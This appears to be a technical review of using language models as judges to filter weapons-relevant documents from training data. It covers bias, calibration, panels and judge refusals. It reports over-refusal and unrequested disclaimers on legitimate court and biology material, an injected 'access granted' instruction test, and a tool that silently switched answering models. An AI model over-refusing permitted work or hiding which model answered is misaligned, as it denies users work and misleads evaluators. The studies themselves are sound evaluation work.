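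OpenAI advises developers to write short policies with precise definitions, use headers, state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and repeat the output instructions near the top and bottom of the prompt. It also suggests adding a route to human review for ambiguous situations. For a policy that covers several categories, it recommends about 300 to 600 tokens per category. OpenAI publishes no accuracy figures for different lengths, so its advice on length is only a reasonable starting point for experiments.

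### Surface features of the text

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), from the AI company Cohere, is the largest test of how irrelevant features affect verdicts. Each judge saw pairs of chatbot answers, not documents, and had to say which answer was safer or whether they tied. The judges were 11 models from five families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, tested on 2,303 pairs that trained annotators had already compared. The topics were misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and the sexual abuse of children.

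Overall, the judges agreed with the annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, and agreement within individual categories ranged from 47% to 78%. Most judges did best on child abuse material, and all 11 agreed with the annotators on fewer than 60% of the self-harm pairs. The annotators were trained in detail on what counts as safe, while the judges got a short instruction and a few examples, so they probably disagreed partly because they applied different standards.

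Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then made copies of the answers with one irrelevant change. They added an apology at the start, a fake source, or a friendly offer of more help at the end. They also lengthened answers without changing their meaning, and swapped the order of the two answers. A judge should call a tie between an answer and its altered copy, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology by a net 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o by 83. This is probably because chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so judges associate apologies with safety even when harmful content follows.

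The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, in which the judges compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding an apology to one chatbot's answers changed its share of wins by up to 15 percentage points, and swapping the order of the answers changed it by up to 29 points. Extra length changed it by less than 2.5 points.

A judge could agree often with people and still be swayed by wording. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators as often as any single judge (71%), but it preferred the apologetic copies by 66 points. Command R Plus had the joint lowest agreement (62%) and almost no preference for any of the altered copies. A developer who checks a judge only against expert labels could miss this weakness, especially if the harmless examples share a superficial feature that the hazardous ones lack.

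The size of these effects may not carry over to training data. Order bias can't arise when a judge reads one document at a time, and few web pages begin with a chatbot's apology. The closest equivalents to that apology are probably safety warnings, statements that a text is for educational use, and academic formatting. A developer can test whether these sway the judge by adding, for example, a warning to documents it has already flagged and counting how many it then passes.

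*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested how paraphrasing affects six small safety classification models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Paraphrasing changed the label on 0.06% to 0.8% of texts that a model had confidently called safe, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. The unsafe figures may come from very few texts, since several are simple fractions such as a half and three-quarters. If they hold up, rewording mostly causes these models to miss harmful text. The smaller rate still matters for a filter because nearly all the documents it processes are harmless.

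A document may also contain text that looks like an instruction to the judge. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user message tried to make the model say "access granted" when the system message forbade it. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b resisted 73% of the time and the smaller version 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss models they came from. The test is relevant because the guide puts the document in the user message, but OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, so the results don't measure how often a planted sentence would change a classification.

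### Random variation between runs

Developers usually run judges at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most probable word at each step, but verdicts can still change between repeated runs. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 judges and found that 0% to 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The rate was below 2% for eight of them and highest for GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o.

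Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute part of the variation to the servers that run the models. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change which low-level code does the arithmetic. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, so they change a verdict only if two answers were already almost equally likely. Random flips should therefore occur mostly on borderline documents.

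Changes in verdicts between runs also tend to cancel out in totals. No chatbot's share of wins changed by more than 0.6 points, even with the least consistent judges. A single run is usually good enough for estimating how much of a collection is hazardous, but less reliable for deciding whether to keep a particular document. The Llama judge in *Deep Ignorance* labelled 8,538 documents hazardous. If 1% of all its verdicts had changed on a second run, about 750 documents would have received different labels.

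### Repeating the question

The simplest remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a document with probability *p* in each run, and its runs are independent, the majority of three runs is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

If the judge misclassifies a document 10% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if the judge misapplies a clause in the rubric and so misclassifies another document 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 97.2% of the time. Voting makes the judge return its usual answer more often, whether or not that answer is right.

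Repeating an identical prompt also doesn't reduce sensitivity to phrasing, because every run uses the same words. A developer can vary the wording or the order of the criteria between runs so that the vote averages over these effects too. Sharma and colleagues varied the order in their bioRxiv screen and averaged three runs. Weng and colleagues suggest combining verdicts from several equivalent versions of a policy, but they haven't tested whether this preserves accuracy.

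### Panels of different models

A panel of judges can correct one judge's mistake if the others don't share it. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of hazardous documents. If their misses are independent, a majority vote catches about 90%. If they all miss the same documents, it catches only 80%. If they all miss the same 10% and each misses another 10% at random, it catches about 87%. Flagging a document when any judge flags it would raise this to almost 90% but produce more false alarms, and no voting rule can catch the 10% that every judge misses.

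Language models share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. He estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The panel of nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

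The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs labelled examples to identify the best judge. The questions were also about everyday language, and the dataset includes many human answers because people disagree about them. Judges might share fewer errors on technical documents, or more if they all lack the same specialist knowledge.

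Other studies also find that panels provide fewer independent votes than they have members. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier models, even those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing the three strongest models is therefore a poor way to get three independent opinions. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

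Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, used a panel of three models to label specialist text, though in finance, medicine and law rather than weapons. They generated 26,460 harmful and harmless questions that a user might ask a chatbot, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-Max label them. They chose models from different developers to reduce the chance that the models would misread a technical term in the same way. Each model reasoned step by step and then chose one of 13 harm categories or "unharmful". Choi and colleagues kept a question only if at least two models chose the same label.

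All three models agreed on 64.3% of the questions and two agreed on another 30.9%. The team discarded the remaining 4.8%. The models were unanimous on 50% of the questions in medicine, the field closest to biological weapons, compared with 76% in finance. In one published example, two models classed a question about how to perform a routine test for a wrist condition as harmful medical advice and the third called it harmless, so a majority vote would label it harmful.

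Experts then checked the panel's labels in the test set and agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.89 for the questions and 0.98 for the chatbot answers. There are several reasons to discount these figures. The experts checked only finance, where the models had agreed most often. They were also co-authors who work in banking, and they saw the panel's label before choosing their own. Before that, the team had discarded the questions on which no two models agreed, whereas a data filter has to keep or remove every document.

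Panels should work better against errors that differ from model to model, and sensitivity to phrasing seems to be such an error. For every pair of judges in Weng and colleagues' test, the cases where rewording changed one judge's verdict overlapped by less than 20% with the cases where it changed the other's. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also reduced the effect of irrelevant features by combining three models, two of which had opposite biases about the order of the answers. Apologies and answer order still affected this panel, and its agreement with human annotators was 70%, compared with 71% for the best single judge.

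Disagreement within a panel is an easy way to choose documents for experts to read, but experts should also read a sample of the documents that the panel unanimously passes, just as they should for a single judge. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong about the same document.

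## Can the judge's scores be read as probabilities?

A score of 0.8 can be read as an 80% chance that a document is hazardous only if about 80% of the documents with that score are hazardous. A judge that meets this condition at every score is calibrated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out that calibration depends on the collection of documents as well as the judge, so scores that work as probabilities for research papers may not work for news articles.

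Calibration is separate from ranking. A judge that gives every hazardous document 0.6 and every harmless one 0.5 ranks them perfectly, and a threshold of 0.55 would separate them, but neither score is a sensible estimate of the probability that a document is hazardous. A developer who has labelled documents can therefore choose a threshold without knowing what probabilities the scores correspond to.

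Probabilities are still useful because a developer can calculate with them. Adding them up gives an estimate of how many hazardous documents the collection contains. They also make it possible to choose a removal threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hazardous document is *k* times as bad as losing a harmless one, the developer should remove every document with a probability above 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), which is about 2% when *k* is 50. By the same formula, the threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues tried would imply that a miss is about 94 times as bad as a false alarm, if their classifier's scores were calibrated.

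### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the judge how confident it is. The answer is usually its confidence in its own verdict, so the developer has to convert it into a hazard score. For example, a verdict of "harmless" with 95% confidence becomes a hazard score of 0.05. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) argues that stated confidence has a bad reputation partly because researchers skipped this step.

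The study tested nine models on three yes-or-no tasks, one of them biomedical. After conversion, most models' stated confidence ranked the cases well, but a model typically used only six distinct levels of confidence, and 58% of the cases shared the most common one. A developer who wants to remove 2% of a collection might therefore find that the closest available thresholds remove 0.5% or 9%. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six tests, so the extra digits added no useful information.

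Stated confidence also tends to be too high. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that most stated confidences fall between 80% and 100%, usually on multiples of five.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) took prompts for judging summaries and factual claims and added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, these additions cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points. Recent flagship models stayed as accurate with the longer prompt, while older ones such as GPT-4o became less accurate.

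Hsiao also found that stated confidence now outperforms scores based on token probabilities on OpenAI's newest flagship models. This seems to conflict with Chegini and colleagues' result for an older open-weight model, but the two studies used different measures. Hsiao measured how consistently scores followed human ratings of quality. Chegini and colleagues measured recall at a low false positive rate, which is closer to what a hazard filter needs.

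### Reading the label's probability

A developer who reads the label's probability has to rescale it, because the judge also gives some probability to other words. If "1" gets 0.60 and "0" gets 0.15, the hazard score is 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. This takes one call to the judge and gives much finer scores than asking it for a number.

These scores tend to cluster at the extremes. In the two models whose scores Sun and colleagues could read, 65% to 94% of the answers had a confidence above 0.99. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied nine "guard models", language models trained to flag unsafe chatbot conversations. On one test, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with a confidence of 90% to 100%.

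Reasoning before the verdict crowds the scores even closer to 0 and 1, as Chegini and colleagues also found. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model that reasons first were at 0 or 1.

Extreme scores would be accurate probabilities if the verdicts were nearly always right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on 490 pairs of answers, asking which answer in each pair was better. Where the token probabilities favoured the first answer most strongly, averaging 0.98, that answer won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities in the same top range averaged 0.88, and the first answer won 76% of the time.

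The prompt can also push the score in one direction regardless of what the document contains. Liu and colleagues tested guard models on a single space in place of a user's message. WildGuard gave this input a 99.5% probability of being safe, while a strict version of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard gave it 29.4%.

This method requires token probabilities, which not every developer can get. According to Hsiao, Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, and Google stopped offering them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who runs an open-weight judge, as O'Brien and colleagues did, can read them directly.

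### Counting verdicts over repeated runs

The remaining method works with any model. The developer runs the judge several times on the same document and uses the fraction of "hazardous" verdicts as the score, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. Ten runs allow only 11 possible scores, though, and a threshold as low as 1% would need at least 100 runs per document.

Like a majority vote, the share of repeated runs that flag a document reflects how consistent the judge is, not how often it is right. At a temperature of zero, repeated runs change only a few percent of verdicts, so nearly every document would score 0 or 1.

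Changing the question between runs spreads the scores out more. Sun and colleagues asked each model ten narrower questions about each case, then used labelled examples to fit a formula that weighted the answers. The typical number of distinct confidence levels rose from 6 to 228. But the method improved the ranking in only 4 of 25 tests, mostly for weaker models, and sometimes made a strong model's ranking worse.

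The weights mattered because a "yes" could count as evidence for the category on one question and against it on another. On one task, a plain average of the answers ranked cases about as well as chance. A developer who scores each criterion in a CBRN rubric separately would have the same problem if some criteria describe hazards and others describe exceptions.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts documents into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of documents that are hazardous, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

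ECE = Σ (documents in bin ÷ all documents) × |share hazardous − average score|

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 documents and gives each one either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Score | Documents | Hazardous | Share hazardous | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 18 | 2% | 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78 | 7.8% | | 0.102 |

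The high scores are almost four times as far off as the low ones, but they contribute less than a third of the ECE because they cover so few documents. If the developer changed every score of 0.1 to 0.02, the ECE would fall to 0.030, but 40 of the 100 documents with a score of 0.9 would still be harmless.

The problem is worse on web data. Suppose that in a collection of 100,000 documents, 100 score 0.9, 40 of those are harmless, and the scores for the other 99,900 are exactly right. The ECE would be 0.0003, which looks excellent. A judge that gave all 1,000 documents in the table a score of 0.078 would have an ECE of zero, even though its scores would be useless for filtering.

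A developer should therefore also report the gap for high scores alone, and the number of documents used to calculate it. Here that would be an average score of 0.9 and a hazardous share of 60%, based on 100 documents. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a similar measure for guard models, the share of all test examples that a model misclassifies with over 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers in that study, but their confidence was less reliable. When hazards are rare, the study's measure understates the problem because it divides the errors by all examples instead of only the high-scoring ones.

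The choice of bins also affects the result. Some researchers put the same number of documents in each bin. With ten such bins and a base rate of 1%, the top bin would contain the highest-scoring tenth of the collection, so at least 90% of its documents would be harmless.

Liu and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) on public safety datasets. The lowest average for any guard model was 14.4% on users' messages and 11.4% on chatbots' answers. Llama-Guard 2's ECE on answers to adversarial requests ranged from 5.8% to 39.4%, depending on which chatbot had written them. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.93 on adversarial messages but an ECE of 34.9%. These are older models trained for chat safety, so the figures may not apply to a current general model that judges documents. But they suggest that a developer should check calibration separately for each kind of source, such as research papers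 and lecture transcripts.

### Grades from 0 to 5

Some judges give a grade instead of a probability. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric that grades text from 0 (safe for all audiences) to 5 (highly unsafe). A 1 covers mild profanity, a 3 covers brief mentions of weapons without detail, and a 5 covers hate speech, threats, or instruction in harmful acts. The judge assigns the highest grade that applies and gives a short reason.

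A grade of 4 describes how bad the text is, not how likely it is to meet some definition, so it doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. To convert grades into probabilities, a developer has to choose a definition and find out what share of the documents at each grade meets it.

The rubric covers general harm, and no grade describes technical knowledge useful for weapons. A news report that mentions a chemical weapon could score higher (3) than a politely written laboratory protocol (0). A developer could keep the scale for CBRN filtering but would have to rewrite the description of every grade.

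Maini and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade a sample of web pages with this rubric and treated its grades as the reference. They then scored pages with two systems, a prompted judge (Qwen 2.5-7B) that used the same rubric and a small classifier trained on graded examples. Each page got the higher of the two scores because they cared most about catching unsafe text. Taking the higher score also adds false alarms, as does the rule in the *Deep Ignorance* prompt that any one criterion is enough.

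Small Llama models were rejected as judges partly because they often gave harmless pages a 4 or 5. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure". A prompted CBRN judge could make the same kind of mistake with any text that mentions radiation.

### An audit of high grades

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, checked what such grades mean on a large collection. To find harmful documents among about 500 million web and other texts, they used a classifier that Maini and colleagues had released. It was a trained classifier, a text-embedding model (GTE-large) with a classification layer on top, rather than a prompted judge or the combination of two systems described above. It gave 4.7% of the distinct documents a grade of 3 or higher.

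The team then had Claude Opus 4.6 regrade samples of the high-graded documents. No human experts took part in this check.

- Of 975 documents that the classifier had graded 5, Claude gave 2.7% a 5 and 61% a 0 or 1.
- Claude lowered the grade of 98% of the documents graded 4.
- Claude lowered the grade of 85% of the documents graded 3.

Typical false alarms among the documents graded 5 included internet domain records, spam, source code and safety data sheets. Safety data sheets list a chemical's dangers and how to handle it, so a CBRN filter might also flag them by mistake.

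The percentages for different grades aren't directly comparable, because the team counted any document graded 3 or more as harmful. A document lowered from 5 to 4 is still harmful by that standard, but one lowered from 3 is not. So by Claude's grading, at most 15% of the documents graded 3 belonged in the harmful group, and between 2.7% and 39% of those graded 5 did.

Part of the difference could come from Claude applying the scale more leniently than GPT-4o-mini, whose grades served as the reference for the classifier. But that can't explain why source code got a 5. The classifier's training is a more likely cause. Maini and colleagues added thousands of toxic examples to the training data, and for their larger models they gave every example graded above 0 a hundred times the weight of a safe one. This improves recall but also raises the grades of ordinary text.

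Minder and colleagues could accept many false alarms because they mostly used the grades to decide which documents should get an added comment on their values. A filter with the same errors would delete a lot of harmless text. The audit also didn't measure recall, because the team didn't regrade any documents below 3. It shows that documents given a top grade can fit that grade's description poorly, though it isn't direct evidence about prompted judges.

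### Choosing a threshold from expert labels

A developer can avoid this problem by having experts read documents from the collection that the judge will filter. A random sample would waste most of their time, because hazardous documents are rare. It is more efficient to divide the collection into score bands, sample from each band, and scale each sample's results up to the size of its band. The table shows an invented example in which experts read 1,000 documents from a collection of a million.

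| Score band | Documents | Experts read | Found hazardous | Estimated hazardous in band | Estimated recall if this band and those above go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 1,500 | 82% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 50,000 | 200 | 4 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Below 0.1 | 935,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 | |

The share of hazardous documents in each score band (60%, 15%, 2% and 0%) estimates the probability that a document in that band is hazardous, which the raw scores did not. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should remove bands where more than 1 in 21 documents (4.8%) are hazardous, which sets the score threshold at 0.5. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the cut-off falls to about 1% and the threshold to 0.1, so the filter removes 65,000 documents instead of 15,000.

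The greatest uncertainty is in the bottom band, the documents scoring below 0.1. Experts read 600 of them and found none hazardous, but the true rate could still be up to 0.5% (at 95% confidence), or about 4,700 hazardous documents. Recall at a threshold of 0.1 could then be as low as 54% instead of 100%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these documents are hazardous, experts would have to read about 3,000 and find none.

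Choosing the best of several thresholds on a sample inflates the result on that sample, just as choosing the best of several prompt wordings does. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes a way to avoid this. The developer fixes a list of candidate thresholds before looking at any labels, then calculates an upper limit on the error rate for each one, strict enough that all the limits hold at once with 95% confidence. Among the thresholds whose limit is acceptable, the developer can then pick the one that keeps the most documents. The guarantee holds only if future documents come from the same population as the sample.

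A threshold set on one kind of text may not work on another. *UniGuard* (2026) tested guard models on kinds of input absent from their development data. An uncalibrated model's confidence scores shifted so much that a system acting only on its confident verdicts would have passed most cases to a person or a stronger model.

### Fitting a correction to the scores

Instead of using bands, a developer can fit a smooth curve that turns raw scores into probabilities. The usual methods work on log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), which are 0 for a score of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a score of 0.9.

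Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number, *T*. When *T* is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number, *a*, and adds another, *b*, so it can also shift every score in the same direction. In both cases, the developer chooses the numbers that make the labels in the sample most probable.

In the ECE example, the judge's 0.9 should be 0.60 and its 0.1 should be 0.02. Temperature scaling can't fix both, because the *T* of 5.4 that turns 0.9 into 0.60 also raises 0.1 to 0.40. Platt scaling corrects both scores with *a* = 0.98 and *b* = −1.74. Since *a* is nearly 1, the correction is almost entirely a downward shift, as happens when the judge's scores are calibrated for a collection with a much higher base rate.

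These corrections need labels from the collection being judged. Afrin and Shihab tested them on judges that scored the correctness of answers in eight kinds of task. Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task had a "harm rate" of 0.09, apparently the share of cases in which it made the scores worse. For Platt scaling fitted on a different task, the rate was 0.34. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new collection using only its unlabelled documents. If hazardous documents are rare, a random sample of 16 would probably include none, so 16 labels would be too few.

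Liu and colleagues had similar trouble when they fitted a temperature on one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on users' messages fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the ECE of another guard model, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

### Correcting for the base rate

If the main difference between the labelled sample and the collection is how common hazards are, the developer can correct for it directly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a document is hazardous are the odds before anyone reads it, multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the text. Changing the base rate changes only the first part, so

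corrected log-odds = log-odds from the sample + log-odds of the collection's base rate − log-odds of the sample's base rate

Suppose a developer calibrates a judge on a sample in which half the documents are hazardous, then runs it on a collection where 1 in 1,000 are. The odds that a document is hazardous are about 1,000 times lower in the collection. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the sample, but only about 9 to 1,000 in the collection, which is a probability of 0.9%. A document would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being hazardous. The same arithmetic can correct for training that weighted hazardous documents a hundredfold. Dividing the odds by 100 turns a score of 0.9 into about 0.08.

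The correction assumes that both the hazardous and the harmless documents in the sample resemble those in the collection. Test sets often break this assumption. If the harmless half of a sample is mostly biology papers, the judge will probably give high scores to a larger share of them than of ordinary web pages, and the corrected probabilities will be too low. The developer can check by having experts read a few hundred high-scoring documents from the collection.

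A correction of this kind cannot separate documents that have the same score. In the example above, if a judge never states a confidence above 95%, every document it flags on the balanced scale gets a corrected probability below 2%, including those that experts would immediately recognise as hazardous.

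## What happens when the judge refuses to read the document?

A judge may refuse to score some documents, and a developer can only calibrate the scores it returns. Developers train general language models to decline dangerous requests, and a prompt that contains a weapons-relevant document can trigger a refusal even if it asks only for a label. The documents without a score are then likely to be the ones the developer most wants to find.

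### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from the judge's training. A model trained to decline many requests about weapons may react to the subject of a document instead of the task in the prompt. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, distinguish harmful tasks, such as giving bomb-making instructions, from harmless tasks, such as translating a document that contains them. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts, each paired with nine harmless tasks such as translation and summarisation. For a typical text, Qwen3 produced harmful output on 3.9 of the nine tasks and Llama 3 on 0.2.

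Chu and colleagues count it as a failure when a model continues with a task involving harmful content, arguing that a professional translator should refuse to translate a weapons manual. That standard is reasonable for translation, which passes the harmful content on to a new reader, but it doesn't carry over to judges, whose labels pass on almost none of it. A model trained to stop at harmful content in every task would be a worse judge. None of their nine tasks was classification, and some of the harmless outputs may not have been refusals, so their figures aren't refusal rates.

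Other refusals come from a separate filter that the provider runs around the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models with such filters, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, which a developer might choose for bulk labelling. The filter can block a call before the model writes anything or partway through its reply. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so a document can cause a block even if the instruction is only to classify it. The page lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the affected subjects and mentions no exception for classification.

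Because the filter is separate from the model, a blocked request doesn't show how the model would have judged the document. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different levels of safeguards. A developer could get a verdict on a virology paper from one and a refusal from the other.

Anthropic also made its biology filter broad on purpose. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then rewrote the filter's constitution and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85%. The filter still blocks dual-use biology, along with a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. The verdicts a hazard judge recovers from the update should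 mostly be on ordinary medical and teaching texts. Specialist virology, which the judge most needs to assess, remains blocked.

### What the developer sees

An open refusal is a written reply that declines the task. People recognise one easily, but a simple program may not. If the program takes the first 0 or 1 in the reply as the verdict, it will record "I can't assign a 0 or a 1 to this text" as 0, meaning harmless.

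A refusal can also be an empty reply. Anthropic's servers return a blocked call as a normal response rather than an error, with no content, a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "bio". A program that checks only for errors will miss it. If the block comes partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report that of 305 refusals on one medical exam, 266 were empty and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. A judge that reasons before its verdict could leave similar fragments, and a program might mistakenly extract a verdict from them.

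Hedged replies are harder to classify. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 biology research prompts to 19 models and sorted the replies into five classes.

| Class of reply | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance, with caveats or omissions | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a narrower question | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
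| No usable response | 1.3% |

A hazard judge might partly comply by giving a label followed by a warning, or by calling the text "possibly concerning" without giving a label. A developer could have a second model sort such replies. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models decline requests, a model that did this kind of sorting matched the human coders' agreed label on 95 of 100 replies. If the judge has only two permitted answers, it's simpler to treat any other reply as a failed call.

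A refusal is hardest to notice when the output format requires a verdict, because the model may label as harmless a text it would otherwise decline to judge. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) tested language models as annotators of Bengali social media posts. Of the 46 posts that humans had marked as hateful, the models gave an average of about 37 (80%) a fallback label such as "No" or "Neutral". The models may have misread the posts rather than avoided judging them, but the labels would look the same either way. Allowing a third answer, such as "cannot assess", should reveal some of these cases. Experts can find the rest only by reading documents that the judge labeled harmless.

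A refusal can also change which model does the judging. Developers can have Anthropic's servers send blocked requests to another Claude model, and the response names the model that answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed flagged prompts from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with another model's answers. In a labelling run, the most sensitive documents could get their labels from a judge the developer never tested, so developers should record which model produced each label.

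### Why the losses aren't random

Refusals depend on a document's content, so the documents left after refusals include too few hazardous ones. A developer could ignore calls that failed at random, because the remaining documents would still represent the collection.

Suppose a judge is given 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous. It refuses to read 30 of the hazardous documents and 50 of the harmless ones. It catches 63 of the 70 hazardous documents it reads, or 90%.

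| Treatment of the 80 refused documents | Hazardous documents caught | Recall | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 63 of 70 | 90% | 0 |
| Counted as safe | 63 of 100 | 63% | 0 |
| Counted as hazardous | 93 of 100 | 93% | 50 |

The 90% recall covers only the documents the judge didn't refuse. It doesn't describe any possible filter, because a filter must either keep each refused document in the training data or remove it. If the 80 refusals had been spread randomly across the documents, they would have included about one hazardous document, and recall would have been about 89% even with refusals counted as safe.

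In this example, 30 of the 80 refused documents (37.5%) are hazardous, compared with 1% of the whole collection. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents it reads, its precision is 39% with refusals counted as safe, so a refusal is about as good a sign of hazard as a flag. Counting refusals as hazardous adds 50 false alarms but lowers precision only to 38%.

Refusals also cause errors in other uses of a judge. If a developer drops the refused documents before estimating how common hazards are, only 70 of the remaining 9,920 documents are hazardous, so the estimate is 0.7% instead of 1%. The problem is worse if a program records refusals as 0 and the developer trains a classifier on the labels, because some of the most obviously hazardous documents would then be labeled harmless in the training data.

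### Refusal rates on legitimate material

Most public measurements of refusal come from tasks other than document labelling. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) is one of the closest. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries, and its criminal cases describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. The researchers turned 100 extracts from public rulings into 5,200 translation and summarisation requests in four languages, and sent each request three times to each of five open-weight models.

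| Model | Refused, summaries | Refused, translations | Added a disclaimer, summaries | Added a disclaimer, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma almost never refused, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. A refusal count would not include these warnings, and in a labelling task the extra text could break the program that reads the verdict.

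Wuhrmann and colleagues ranked 648 candidates by severity before choosing the 100 extracts. Refusals and disclaimers clustered in the top 100 and were rare below that, so a hazard filter would be most likely to lose verdicts on the most severe documents. Refusals also varied with the target language. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French and 1.9% of those into German, though the content was the same. About 27% of the variation was chance, so a model might refuse a document on one run and process it on the next. Retrying until the judge returns a verdict would discard the evidence from the refusal, so a developer should record both.

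These rates may overstate the problem for labelling, because a translation repeats the disturbing text and a label doesn't. There is slight evidence of this in the study itself, where three language models ranked the extracts by comparing them in pairs and picking the one that described more severe harm. Their rankings agreed closely, so they must have returned verdicts on a large share of the texts. But the final extracts are 89% sexual content or content involving minors and 11% physical violence, so the results don't show how the models would treat technical writing about weapons. Llama 3.3 70B was also the judge used by O'Brien and colleagues, whose published counts include only 1s and 0s and so don't show whether it refused any documents.

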